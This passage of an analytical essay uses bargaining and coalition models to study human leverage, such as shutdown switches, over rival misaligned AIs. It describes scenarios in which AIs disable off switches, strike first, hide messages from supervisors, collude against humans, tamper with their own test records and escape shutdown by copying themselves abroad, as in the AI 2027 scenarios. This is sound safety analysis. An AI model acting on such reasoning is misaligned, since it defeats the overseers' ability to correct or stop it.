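Governments can also give conflicting orders about a single AI. If B's developer is in one country and 40 per cent of B's copies run on a host in another, the second government might tell the host to ignore the first government's order to stop B. The developer could then stop only the other 60 per cent, unless it had kept a way to disable the hosted copies remotely.

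Similar disputes arise inside the United States. According to Broadband Breakfast, a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors proposed in November to keep state laws that protect people better. A fight over who sets the rules could delay the audits and reports that officials would need before ordering anyone to stop B.

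### Who should hold the switch

If only B's company can stop B, it may hesitate because B earns it money, but a government that can also stop B may do so for political reasons. Giving more parties the power to stop B makes it more likely that one of them will act in an emergency, and also that one will act when it shouldn't.

Critics who fear that officials would misuse such powers can cite the Fable 5 order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. Just Security mentions speculation that the government was singling the company out. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials would be far more likely to misuse a mandatory switch, or create new problems with it, than to stop an intrusion in time. Anthropic does not oppose a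 government power to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a statute seems better than leaving the decision to companies, since the government was able to act in June without one.

An invented example shows the effect of the number of holders. Suppose that three parties, perhaps B's company, a federal agency and a state, each have a 30 per cent chance of failing to act in a real emergency and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to stop B in a given year. Suppose also that they decide independently.

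| Who can stop B | Chance that B keeps running in an emergency | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Holders A must win over to have B stopped | Holders B must win over to stay on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 30% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 3% | 14% | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 22% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 |
| All three together | 66% | 0.01% | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns matter when the AIs try to influence the decision. If any one of the three parties can stop B, A needs to persuade or deceive only the most gullible of them. If all three must agree, B needs only one of them to protect it, and its own company is an obvious candidate. Requiring two of the three looks like a reasonable compromise on these numbers, though it still leaves B running in more than a fifth of emergencies.

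The three parties are less independent than assumed if they read the same test results, as they probably would. A convincing forgery from A could then mislead all of them at once, and requiring two signatures would add little. Separate evaluators would help if they were truly independent. California's experts recommend licensing auditors and consider having the state assign them their work. According to CalMatters, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the state senate that auditors feel soft pressure to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

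Another option is to let any one party impose a short stop but require a second party to extend it. This would suit cases where a few days' delay does B's legitimate users little harm. The Kill Switch Act has a weaker check. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, but the company could still ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

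Promises to B are also harder to keep when several parties hold this power over it. B's company may agree to leave B running in return for honest work, but under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could still order B shut down the next day.

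## How control over an AI becomes bargaining power

In the earlier example, B would give up as much as nineteen points of its chance of success to avoid deletion. That is the most people could get from B for sparing it, and they might get much less. In bargaining theory, the predicted settlement between zero and nineteen points depends mainly on how each side would fare if the talks failed. The power to shut B down matters because it changes how B would fare in that case.

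### The disagreement point

Suppose B and its company can produce 100 units of value together and divide them however they like. If they reach no agreement, the company gets 30 units by going back to an older model, and B gets 10 by working alone. Neither will accept less than it would get without a deal. The other 60 units exist only if they agree, and two equally good bargainers would probably split them evenly, giving the company 60 in total and B 40.

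Suppose the company would switch B off if the talks failed. B's disagreement payoff drops from 10 to 0, which leaves 70 units to split. The company gets 65 and B gets 35, so the company has gained five units without switching B off. But if the company's other products depend on B, the company might also lose 20 of its 30 units by switching it off. It would then get only 55, which is less than it got without the threat.

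In this example, the company's share rises by half of what a shutdown would take from B and falls by half of what it would take from the company. The threat therefore helps the company only if a shutdown would hurt B more than it would hurt the company. A company that would lose more than B could decide never to shut B down, but B would then have no reason to concede anything.

The mathematician John Nash proposed this rule in 1950. Let u_H be what people get from an agreement and u_A what the AI gets, and let d_H and d_A be what they get without one. Nash's solution is the agreement that makes the product (u_H − d_H) × (u_A − d_A) as large as possible. In the first version of the example, the product is largest, at 900, when each side gains 30 units.

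A later version allows for unequal bargainers by maximising (u_H − d_H)^(1−p) × (u_A − d_A)^p, where p is the AI's bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1, including advantages such as patience and speed. If p were 0.8, B would take 80 per cent of the 60 units and end up with 58, leaving the company 42.

### Mohseni's condition

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this rule to people and AI, treating each as a single party. The two parties divide one unit of resources, with people getting a share x and the AI getting the rest. The AI uses its share to produce whatever serves its goal, and its capability is how much it produces per unit of resources. We can treat honest work or a list of security holes as if it were a share of resources, because the AI also gives something up to provide it.

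The result depends on four quantities:

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it does not need them.
- γ (gamma) is the cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human cooperation.
- x_h is the share that leaves people exactly as well off as they were before AI.
- x̄ is the smallest share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure working. The AI is fully productive only if people get at least this much.

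Suppose the AI does not care about people at all, and its full output with all the resources is 1. If it gives people a share x and they cooperate, it produces 1 − x. Without them it would produce θ, minus whatever cost γ they impose. It prefers the agreement if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, or equivalently if x is less than (1 − θ) + γ. People are better off than before AI only if x is greater than x_h. Both can hold only if

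x_h < (1 − θ) + γ.

So people have two sources of leverage, the AI's need for them and their ability to hurt it, and the two simply add up.

Even when this condition is met, there may be no suitable deal, because the AI may be unwilling to give people enough to keep their institutions working. A suitable deal does exist if x̄ is also below (1 − θ) + γ. (Mohseni assumes throughout that γ is no greater than θ.) For example, suppose x_h is 0.2, θ is 0.9, γ is 0.15 and x̄ is 0.3. The AI would give people up to 0.25 in return for full cooperation, but this is below x̄ and so too little to get it. Without full cooperation, the AI would give people at most about 0.17, so no deal leaves them better off than before AI, even though x_h is below 0.25.

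Shutdown belongs in γ because it stops machines that would otherwise have kept working for the AI. Retraining and cuts to existing compute belong there too. The loss of human labour and new chips belongs in θ because it happens whenever people stop cooperating. If a shutdown switch had a one-in-six chance of permanently stopping an AI whose independence was 0.9, the expected loss would be 0.15. If the switch were certain to work, γ would equal θ and the AI would accept almost any terms.

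The table uses x_h = 0.2 and x̄ = 0.1. In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, x_h is 0.2 if AI makes resources that humans control five times as productive. The last two columns apply Nash's rule with equal bargaining power.

| θ | γ | Most the AI would give | Can people get more than 0.2? | Agreed share if failed talks leave people as they were before AI | Agreed share if failed talks cost people half their pre-AI welfare |
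|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | No | No deal | No deal |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.175 | No | No deal | 0.12 |

At θ = 0.7, the AI needs people enough to leave them better off than before, even if they cannot hurt it. At θ = 0.9, it no longer needs them enough, but a γ of 0.15 makes up for the reduced dependence. If the AI's capability then doubles and people can still impose only the same absolute cost, γ falls to 0.075 and the condition fails again.

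This could happen if the AI grew beyond the operators' reach. Suppose its output is 100 units and operators can stop copies that produce 15 of them. If it doubles its output by running more copies on machines they cannot reach, those 15 units are only 7.5 per cent of the new total. But a shutdown that still reached every copy would remove the same fraction of the AI's output as before, however capable it had become. Mohseni assumes that γ falls as capability grows and does not derive this from the model. The assumption seems right for fines or the loss of a single data centre, but whether it holds for shutdown depends on how many copies the operators can still reach.

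A rival can make γ larger, turning a temporary shutdown from a weak threat into a strong one. In the earlier example, shutting B down but keeping its weights cut its chance of success from 20 per cent to 3, largely because A kept working in the meantime. If we treat B's chance of success as its output and assume that B no longer needs people, γ is 0.85. If B had no rival and could wait, the same shutdown might cut its chance only from 20 per cent to 18, for a γ of 0.1.

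### Why a possible deal may still be a poor one

The last column of the table assumes that failed talks would cost people half of what they had before AI. In the two cases where people could have had more than 0.2, they settle for 0.17 or 0.15. They end up worse off than before AI even though the AI would have accepted a deal that left them better off. Mohseni proves that the agreed human share never rises when people have more to lose from failed talks, or when the AI becomes more independent or a better bargainer.

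So operators can lose leverage over B even if they can still shut it down. If hospitals and banks dismiss the staff who could do B's work, or let their older systems decay, shutting B down could leave them worse off than before they had it. B can then hold out for better terms. Keeping the staff and maintaining the older systems would strengthen the operators' position, but this costs money, and B's customers have little reason to pay for it.

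An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only what it had to. In the third row, where half of people's earlier welfare is at stake, it would give them a share of 0.1, just enough to keep human labour and institutions working. People would then have about 62 per cent of the welfare they had before AI.

Mohseni also ran the model with 16,384 combinations of parameter values, setting γ to zero. In 62.3 per cent of them, some deal would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other. The deal predicted by Nash's rule would have done so in only 36.8 per cent, and the difference came from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

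### Who gets the leverage

B may have several operators, so it also matters whether one can replace another. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get the same input from any of several identical groups, no group gets more than it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input.

Whoever controls something an AI cannot get elsewhere has leverage over it. Suppose B needs a data centre, and three cloud hosts could each profitably supply one at any price above 10. If one asks for 15, another can win the contract by asking for 14, and this continues until the price reaches 10. If the hosts have different minimum prices, the winner gets at most the second-lowest minimum. The hosts could keep the price higher by acting as a cartel, and a single host with no competitors could do so alone.

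In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 per cent of the population controls computing and its supply chain. This elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI gives human welfare no weight. For everyone else to stay better off at an independence of only 0.5, the AI would have to give human welfare a weight of 0.81 out of 1. The example shows how unequal the outcome could be, but Mohseni also assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the elite's values for both, the majority would stay better off at 0.5 even if the AI gave human welfare no weight. The gap therefore comes from those two assumptions and not from control of computing alone.

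Mohseni's theorem is about supplies, so applying it to off switches is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because an operator can sell A the shutdown of B, or sell B a promise not to shut it down. The number of operators each AI has to win over then affects how much it must pay as well as its chance of success.

Suppose that A would give up six points of its chance in exchange for B's deletion, as in the earlier example, and that losing B would be as bad for its three operators as losing two, three and five points respectively. If any one of them can delete B alone, they compete, and A can get the deletion for about three points. But B needs all three to hold back. If each asks B for seven points without consulting the others, the total is 21, and B would give up at most 19 to avoid deletion. B then has no reason to make a deal with any of them.

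If all three operators must act together, A has to cover at least ten points of losses, which is more than it would give up. B needs only one operator to refuse, so it can make a deal with whichever one asks for the least.

To get large concessions from A for shutting B down, a government therefore needs to be the only party that can do it, or at least to stop others from offering to do it for less. To get large concessions from B, it must assure B that the other operators won't shut it down either. Neither arrangement ensures that the public benefits, because B's company could accept concessions that raise its profits while other people bear the risk of leaving B on.

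### When the same power gives a reason to strike first

In Mohseni's model, people do better if they can hurt the AI more. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a conflict in which this kind of power leaves both sides worse off. People and a misaligned AI each choose between attacking the other and ignoring it. People can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI can attack by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each side.

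| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI ignores people, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If it attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. People do better by attacking in either case, and so does the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one for any payoffs in the same order. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker takes the other side's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking first is better than defending.

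The last assumption explains most of the difference from Nash bargaining. In Nash's model, if either party walks out, both get their disagreement payoffs. Here, a party that strikes first can stop the other from responding. An AI that expects people to shut it down would then do better to disable the off switch than to negotiate over it.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering only the AI's choice. If people might shut down a misaligned AI and confronting them has a finite cost, the AI will almost always favour removing the risk at some point. In this model, the AI can be certain of avoiding shutdown only through confrontation, and a believable assurance would give it another way. The claim covers "almost all" possible goals, so the earlier objection to Turner and colleagues' result also applies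 here.

Salib and Goldstein also find that a threat of shutdown cannot deter an AI that already expects people to shut it down. In Mohseni's model, even a modest chance of shutdown after a deal would weaken people's position. If θ is 0.9 and γ is 0.15, as in the third row of the table, but there is a 10 per cent chance that people will permanently shut the AI down even after a deal, the agreement is worth 0.9 × (1 − x) to the AI. The most it would give people then falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, which is no longer enough to leave them better off than before AI.

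One response is to give AIs a legal right against shutdown. Salib and Goldstein model this by letting people use the AI for human purposes while sparing it the worst treatment. In their example, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying instead of 1,000 by fighting, and people get 3,500 instead of the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The right prevents conflict only if people can give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000 for themselves. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, they cannot do both, so no version of the right will work.

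Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that continued trade becomes worth more than a single successful attack. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than an attack worth 5,000. They value future exchanges as much as present ones, and suggest that discounting future exchanges would generally just increase the number needed. That is too optimistic if people can still shut the AI down. If the chance of a shutdown after each exchange is above about 0.06 per cent, the AI will get fewer than 1,667 exchanges on average, and trade is never worth as much to it as a successful attack.

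Salib and Goldstein note that a switch that still works after the AI attacks can discourage conflict even if it is imperfect. With their numbers, if people had more than a 40 per cent chance of stopping the AI after a first strike and leaving it with nothing, attacking people who ignored it would be worth less to the AI than the 3,000 it would get from peace. The AI would then prefer peace as long as it expected people to keep the peace too. But it could not expect that, because people would still get 5,000 by attacking an AI that ignored them. For peace to last, people must also be better off not using the switch.

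Salib and Goldstein also describe a case closer to ordinary bargaining, in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and people and the AI have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If a better off switch raised people's chance of winning to 70 per cent, people could expect 56 per cent from war and the AI 24. Nash's rule with equal bargaining power would then give people 66 per cent and the AI 34. The better switch improves people's terms because the two sides can settle before either attacks. If the AI could destroy the switch before they settled, the same improvement would give it more reason to do so.

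### How well the models fit two rival AIs

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player and argue that this may be realistic for the first very capable system, because its copies would share goals and it might draw investment away from competitors. But A and B have different goals by assumption, and a model with only one AI cannot represent an attack on B that may help A. One of Mohseni's extensions includes AIs that compete for human cooperation, which raises the human share to at most 1 − θ. This competition gives people nothing if neither AI needs them. The extension does not consider the three-party case, in which AIs compete to have people shut down a rival.

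Humans also have differing interests. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company keeps most of the benefit of shutting down a misaligned AI, while the risk of retaliation falls on anyone who might side with the company. The company may therefore be too willing to act against B when B is dangerous to everyone else, although the revenue it earns from B gives it a reason not to act.

Both models also assume that each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose. Suppose again that θ is 0.9 and γ is 0.15, so that the AI would give people up to 0.25. If it wrongly believes that γ is only 0.05, it will offer no more than 0.15. People who need 0.2 will refuse, and the talks will fail even though both sides could have gained from a deal. People can also overestimate their leverage. If they think θ is 0.7 and ask for 0.28, the AI will refuse, and they may take the refusal for a bluff. A demonstration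 that the switch works could correct the AI's mistake, but people would have to rely on the AI to learn how independent it is, and it may have reason to hide its abilities.

Another assumption is that more resources always serve the AI's goal. An AI that needed only 60 per cent of the available resources would lose nothing by leaving people the rest, and could do so even if they had no leverage. Once it had enough compute, offering it more would have little influence. Shutdown would still be a serious threat until the AI finished its task, but might be no threat afterwards.

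Mohseni agrees that an AI may leave people alone if it can get everything it wants without taking what they have. Whether it can matters most once people have lost both kinds of leverage, because an AI that always wants more would then leave them alone only if it cared about them for its own reasons. When x_h is 0.2, a fully independent AI with a capability of 10 would have to give people's welfare a weight of at least 0.76 out of 1 for them to be better off than before AI. With a capability of 100, the weight would have to be at least 0.97. These numbers depend on the units in which Mohseni measures the two sides' payoffs, but the required weight approaches 1 in any units as capability grows. It does not have to rise towards 1 if the value the AI gets from extra resources does not grow with its capability.

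## Siding with one AI, or with neither

People dealing with two rival AIs, A and B, have more options than threatening or sparing one of them. They can act against B in return for something from A, with measures ranging from restriction to deletion. They can protect A from its own operator or move chips to it. They can also stay neutral or try to stop both.

Unlike the other options, protection helps A against people, not against B. A's company can promise not to delete A, but only an outsider such as a government can protect A if the company changes its mind. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of beating B if it survives, but there is a 25 per cent chance that its company deletes it first. A's overall chance of winning is then 45 per cent, so reliable protection could raise it by up to 15 percentage points. If B wins whenever A is deleted, protecting A would lower B's chance by the same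 amount.

### When a weak party is worth having as an ally

In 1908 the German sociologist Georg Simmel described a third party that benefits from a conflict between two rivals. He called it the *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices, because each rival may reward it for helping or for staying out. In Simmel's account, the third party needs only enough strength to tip the balance between the other two, so a small party in an evenly divided parliament can get a lot from either side. The third party loses this advantage if the rivals settle their quarrel.

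In the 1950s the American sociologist Theodore Caplow turned this kind of reasoning into predictions. He assumed that each of three parties wants to control as many of the others as it can, that the stronger partner in an alliance controls the weaker, and that allies add their strengths together. Suppose two AIs, A and B, have strengths of 4 and 3, and people have 2, so that any two can beat the third. A would control either ally, so it will accept either. B would rather join people, whom it could control, than A, which would control it. People would be controlled by whichever AI they joined, so they have no preference. Caplow's theory predicts that A and B will not ally with each other and that people will ally with one of them, which puts the weakest party on the winning side. If A's strength rises to 6, it can beat the other two together and doesn't need an ally.

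William Gamson's later theory assumes that allies divide their gains in proportion to their strength. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, restates both theories mathematically. With the same strengths, people would get two fifths of the gains in an alliance with B but only a third in an alliance with A. B would get three fifths with people and three sevenths with A. B and people should therefore choose each other. A weak ally is attractive here because it takes a smaller share, as long as it is strong enough for the alliance to win. Chicago Policy Review's *How Should We Understand Alliance Formation in a Multilateral World?* cautions that an alliance with a fixed gain to share should not admit a member that adds little or nothing to its chance of winning.

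People's strength in a contest between rival AIs is hard to estimate, because their main asset is the power to retrain, restrict or shut down the systems, and that power might not work. It makes more sense to ask how much difference it would make to each AI.

### An illustration with three parties

Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 100 that only one of them can win. If people do nothing, A wins 60 per cent of the time and B wins 40 per cent. People can try to stop either AI. The attempt works with probability r, and the other AI then gets the prize. If it fails, it changes nothing. These numbers are invented and separate from those in the earlier example. The table shows how much each AI wins on average.

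| What people do | A, if r = 0.9 | B, if r = 0.9 | A, if r = 0.3 | B, if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Act against B | 96 | 4 | 72 | 28 |
| Act against A | 6 | 94 | 42 | 58 |
| Try to stop both | 9.6 | 9.4 | 50.4 | 40.6 |

(The last row assumes that the two attempts succeed or fail independently.)

At r = 0.9, human backing is worth 36 to A and 54 to B compared with neutrality. But if people would otherwise back the rival, their backing is worth 90 to either AI. At r = 0.3, that 90 falls to 30. The value of being backed instead of the rival is always 100 times r, whichever AI is stronger, because the choice of side matters only when the attempt works, and the AI that people back then gets the whole prize.

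People can therefore ask for the most if each AI believes they will certainly back one of the two. If A expects them to stay neutral unless it offers them something, it will give up no more than 36 for their help. Because B is weaker, it would give up more than A for help. A would give up more than B to keep people neutral, since A would lose 54 if they backed B, while B would lose 36 if they backed A.

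If the switch works only against B, people can still offer A something worth 36 and threaten B with an equal loss. But they can't help B, so the most they can offer B is to leave it alone.

The table leaves out what people want for themselves. If they act against B at r = 0.9, there is a 96 per cent chance that the prize goes to A, which is also misaligned. They benefit only if what A gives them in return is still worth something after A has won, or helps them prevent A from winning. A list of security holes they can fix immediately might do that, and so might evidence that lets them recognise A's misalignment. A promise of good treatment after the victory is worth much less. Only trying to stop both AIs can keep the prize from both, and the chance of success is 81 per cent at r = 0.9 but only 9 per cent at r = 0.3.

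### Keeping the AIs from cooperating

Suppose r is 0.9 and people charge 20 for their support. If only one AI pays, people act against the other. If both or neither pay, people stay neutral.

| | B pays | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A 40, B 20 | A 76, B 4 |
| A refuses | A 6, B 74 | A 60, B 40 |

Each AI does better by paying, whatever the other does. So both pay, people collect 40, and each AI ends up 20 worse off than if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Salib and Goldstein's model, but here people benefit from it.

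*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) analyses outsiders in this position, who lose if the players cooperate. It considers three ways to prevent cooperation: bribes, penalties and sabotaging communication. One of its two games is a prisoner's dilemma that the players repeat indefinitely. Repetition makes cooperation easier, because each AI can keep refusing to pay as long as the other refuses. If the choice in the table came up every month, A would gain 16 by breaking an understanding to refuse once, and would then lose 20 in every later month in which both paid.

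An operator that rents chips to the highest bidder every week can withdraw them from an AI that stops cooperating. But selling favours in such small amounts also gives the AIs many chances to learn not to bid against each other. Deletion happens only once, so an AI that has secured its rival's deletion need not fear that rival's response.

Posner and colleagues' other game is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone, so each goes after the stag only if confident that the other will. A plot by A and B to disable the off switches could have the same structure. Suppose each AI gets 40 by working quietly, 60 if both join the plot, and 5 if it plots alone and people catch it. A should then join only if it thinks there is more than about a 64 per cent chance that B will join too.

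People could try each of the three methods on this plot:

- If they increase the penalty, so that a lone plotter gets nothing, A needs to be 67 per cent confident.
- If they pay 10 to an AI that exposes the other's plot, A needs to be 78 per cent confident. If they pay 25, A does better by exposing B even when it is certain that B would have joined.
- If they cut the channels between the AIs, the threshold stays the same, but A has less reason to be confident.

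On these numbers, a reward for reporting has a far larger effect than a harsher penalty. But people must be able to tell true reports from false ones, because A would also gain from getting B punished for a plot that never existed. The reward also works only if AIs are willing to report on each other, which needs to be tested by experiment.

The leverage people might gain between rival AIs is not a reason to create them. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva calls divide and conquer a second-best strategy, a response to a situation the conqueror would rather change. A second misaligned AI would give people someone to bargain with, but they would also have to stop it. If they had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each AI, independently of the other, their chance of stopping both would be only 81 per cent.

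### Would the AIs side with each other?

Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that A and B would cooperate against people even if they were hostile to each other. The argument assumes several misaligned AIs of roughly equal ability that are becoming far more capable than people and want resources that people hold. One commenter objected that some of the AIs would probably be partly aligned and would form a coalition around their shared sympathy for human interests, and that the misaligned ones would form another in response. This may well be right, but it doesn't help people who face only A and B.

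Ruthenis's next premise is that the powerful can negotiate with each other faster than with the weak. In Ruthenis's story, two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe makes one nation a good offer: help in trapping the other. But the nations meet many times before the tribe's next audience, and the nation with the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute. The other nation grows suspicious, which makes a trap less likely to work, and then makes a better offer of its own.

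The illustration shows why a better offer is usually possible. If A pays people 20 to act against B, A expects 76 and B expects 4. If B instead offers A 17 to refuse, and people then stay neutral, A expects 77 and B expects 23, so both AIs are better off and people get nothing. The shares of A and B add up to 100 however people choose sides, so any payment to people is a loss to the AIs as a pair, and they could always do better by agreeing to keep it.

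The counter-offer works only if A can rely on B to keep its promise. Ruthenis describes several ways in which very capable AIs might make such agreements binding. They might reason so similarly that each can predict what the other will do. They might inspect each other's code. They might also jointly build a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of their own, then give it all their resources. People could not join an agreement of this last kind because they cannot check an AI's goals. If they could, they would not have misaligned AIs. Ruthenis finds these methods plausible for superintelligent systems but thinks the argument works without them.

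I doubt that it does.

The AIs can negotiate a counter-offer quickly, but A still needs a reason to believe that B will honour it once the human threat has passed. An AI that cannot prove its goals to its own developers, who have its weights, may not be able to prove them to a rival either. Ruthenis concedes that each AI might try to sabotage a joint successor in its own favour, but expects superintelligent systems to handle the problem, much as people sometimes manage to agree treaties. It is an open question whether the less capable systems that people could still reliably switch off could do the same.

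Ruthenis also expects supervision to fail, because the AIs could hide messages in ordinary text or code. Another commenter answered that software services often handle one request and then lose all memory of it. An AI used this way would not know who sent the request or whether anyone was watching, and would have little opportunity to conspire. This protects against conspiracy in narrow tasks, but not among agents that keep notes and work for days at a time.

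Finally, Ruthenis argues from history that rival colonisers, oligarchs and executives have often exploited weaker people together. A commenter replied that colonial powers fought each other constantly and that tribes took sides, with very different results. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often playing both sides left the colonised better off, and the commenter did not claim that it generally had. The colonial record is therefore poor evidence that the strong always unite, but it also gives the weak little reason to expect to gain from playing both sides.

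People can retrain, restrict or shut down AI systems, whereas the tribe had only local knowledge to offer. At r = 0.9 that power can decide the contest between the AIs, and people can use it without long negotiations. They could publish a standing offer, such as a reward for the first AI to expose the other. At r = 0.3 they are much closer to the tribe's position, since whatever they offer is small compared with what the AIs can offer each other.

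### What makes A pay once B is gone

In Caplow's model, the parties look only one step ahead. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin consider what happens when the members of a three-man junta look further. Any two of them can remove the third, but the weaker of those two then faces the stronger alone. Suppose AI A has a strength of 4, AI B has 3 and people have 2. If people helped A remove B, they would then face an AI twice as strong as they are. If they helped B remove A, they would still be the weaker of the two survivors. They should therefore refuse both offers, and B should refuse to join A for the same reason. People do best to side with neither AI, although Caplow expects the weakest party to be in every winning alliance.

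The resulting balance lasts only while no party can beat the other two. If A is growing and will soon reach a strength of 6, B and people both have a reason to act against it now, even though people may then have to deal with B.

People can safely help A remove B only if they will still have leverage over A afterwards. Their ability to switch A off might provide it. In the illustration, A expects 100 once B is gone, and a switch that works 90 per cent of the time could reduce that by 90 on average. This is a bigger threat than people had before, when backing B would have reduced A's payoff by only 54. But using the switch would leave people without either AI, so A may doubt that they would use it. A may also use the time after B's removal to escape their control.

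The order of the exchange can reduce the problem. A could begin by giving people things it cannot take back, such as details of the security holes it has found. People could pause B for a month at a time, keep its weights, and renew the pause only while A keeps its side of the deal. The option of restarting B would give people leverage over A, and a replacement if they had to stop A. In the earlier example, A would give up six points of its chance for B's deletion and five for a shutdown with the weights kept, so people would lose little by keeping B in reserve. A would still have to believe that people will keep renewing the pause, and people would have to believe that A will keep providing what it promised.

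### Two scenarios with rival AIs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published two detailed scenarios in which AIs bargain with one another. In the slowdown ending of one of them, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a leading American company called OpenBrain discovers that its most capable AI, Agent-4, may be misaligned. The company locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers then question copies in isolation, and the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to older models, and eventually builds an aligned superintelligence called Safer-4.

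China's leading AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned as well. American diplomats warn the Chinese leadership and offer tests that Safer-4 has designed. The Chinese have older models run the tests, which find nothing wrong, possibly because DeepCent-2 has sabotaged them. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal in which Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest, plus a few per cent more if it lets the Americans replace the Chinese government. To enforce the deal, the two design a new AI, Consensus-1, and chips that can run nothing else. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its own government only about a harmless decoy treaty, so the Americans have in effect sided with an AI against its operator.

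The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions by giving OpenBrain two close American competitors and having Agent-4 resist. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, then joins forces with China's misaligned AI, later called Deep-2. The US government has Agent-4 and a competitor's AI, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and the results are ambiguous. The President orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway. By then Agent-4 is also running in China, and it sends more copies to small data centres around the world before China freezes the ones there. It later publishes its weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen countries begin to use it.

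The United States responds by using compute as leverage over other governments. It offers 15 per cent of its AI computing power to states that let American inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4. Many accept, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 still gain influence over enough weapons to threaten a catastrophe, and the three AIs agree to divide the resources of space.

| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The 2026 scenario |
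|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the misaligned AIs? | OpenBrain can stop Agent-4. China could probably stop DeepCent-2 but trusts it. | The US can stop Agent-4 only at home. China trusts Deep-2. |
| Who negotiates the final deal? | DeepCent-2 and the aligned Safer-4 | Agent-4, Deep-2 and the aligned Elara-3 |
| How do they divide space? | Most to Safer-4 and the Americans, the rest to DeepCent-2 | 50% to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, 25% to Elara-3 for the US and its allies |
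| What enforces the deal? | Consensus-1, on new chips | The same, after months with about 90% of AI computing power switched off |

The most important difference between the two scenarios is whether shutdown works. Commenting on the newer one, Kokotajlo admits it was a flaw in *AI 2027* that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". Once Agent-4 has copies abroad, the shutdown order does it much less harm, and the prospect of that order drives it to look for an ally. This supports Ruthenis's conclusion, though the alliance doesn't depend on any special ability to make binding promises. The newer scenario's author explains that the alliance holds because neither AI can seize power alone.

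Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, yet they get three quarters of space. They ask for more than their strength justifies because they know Elara-3 wants to avoid a destructive war and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. In Mohseni's model, too, people get less when they have more to lose from failed talks.

Both deals also depend on an aligned AI that negotiates for people. *AI 2027* has another ending, in which OpenBrain keeps racing and misaligned AIs from both countries together design Consensus-1, which kills all humans in 2030. The same method of enforcement protects people in the first ending, so the outcome depends on whose goals go into it.

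The similarity between the two scenarios is weak evidence that events would go this way. The newer scenario took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after two other endings had been tried, and Kokotajlo helped choose the events. No one in either scenario bargains with a misaligned AI by offering to shut down its misaligned rival. The scenarios do show how much depends on whether an operator can reach every copy and whether it believes the warnings about its own AI.

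### Staying neutral

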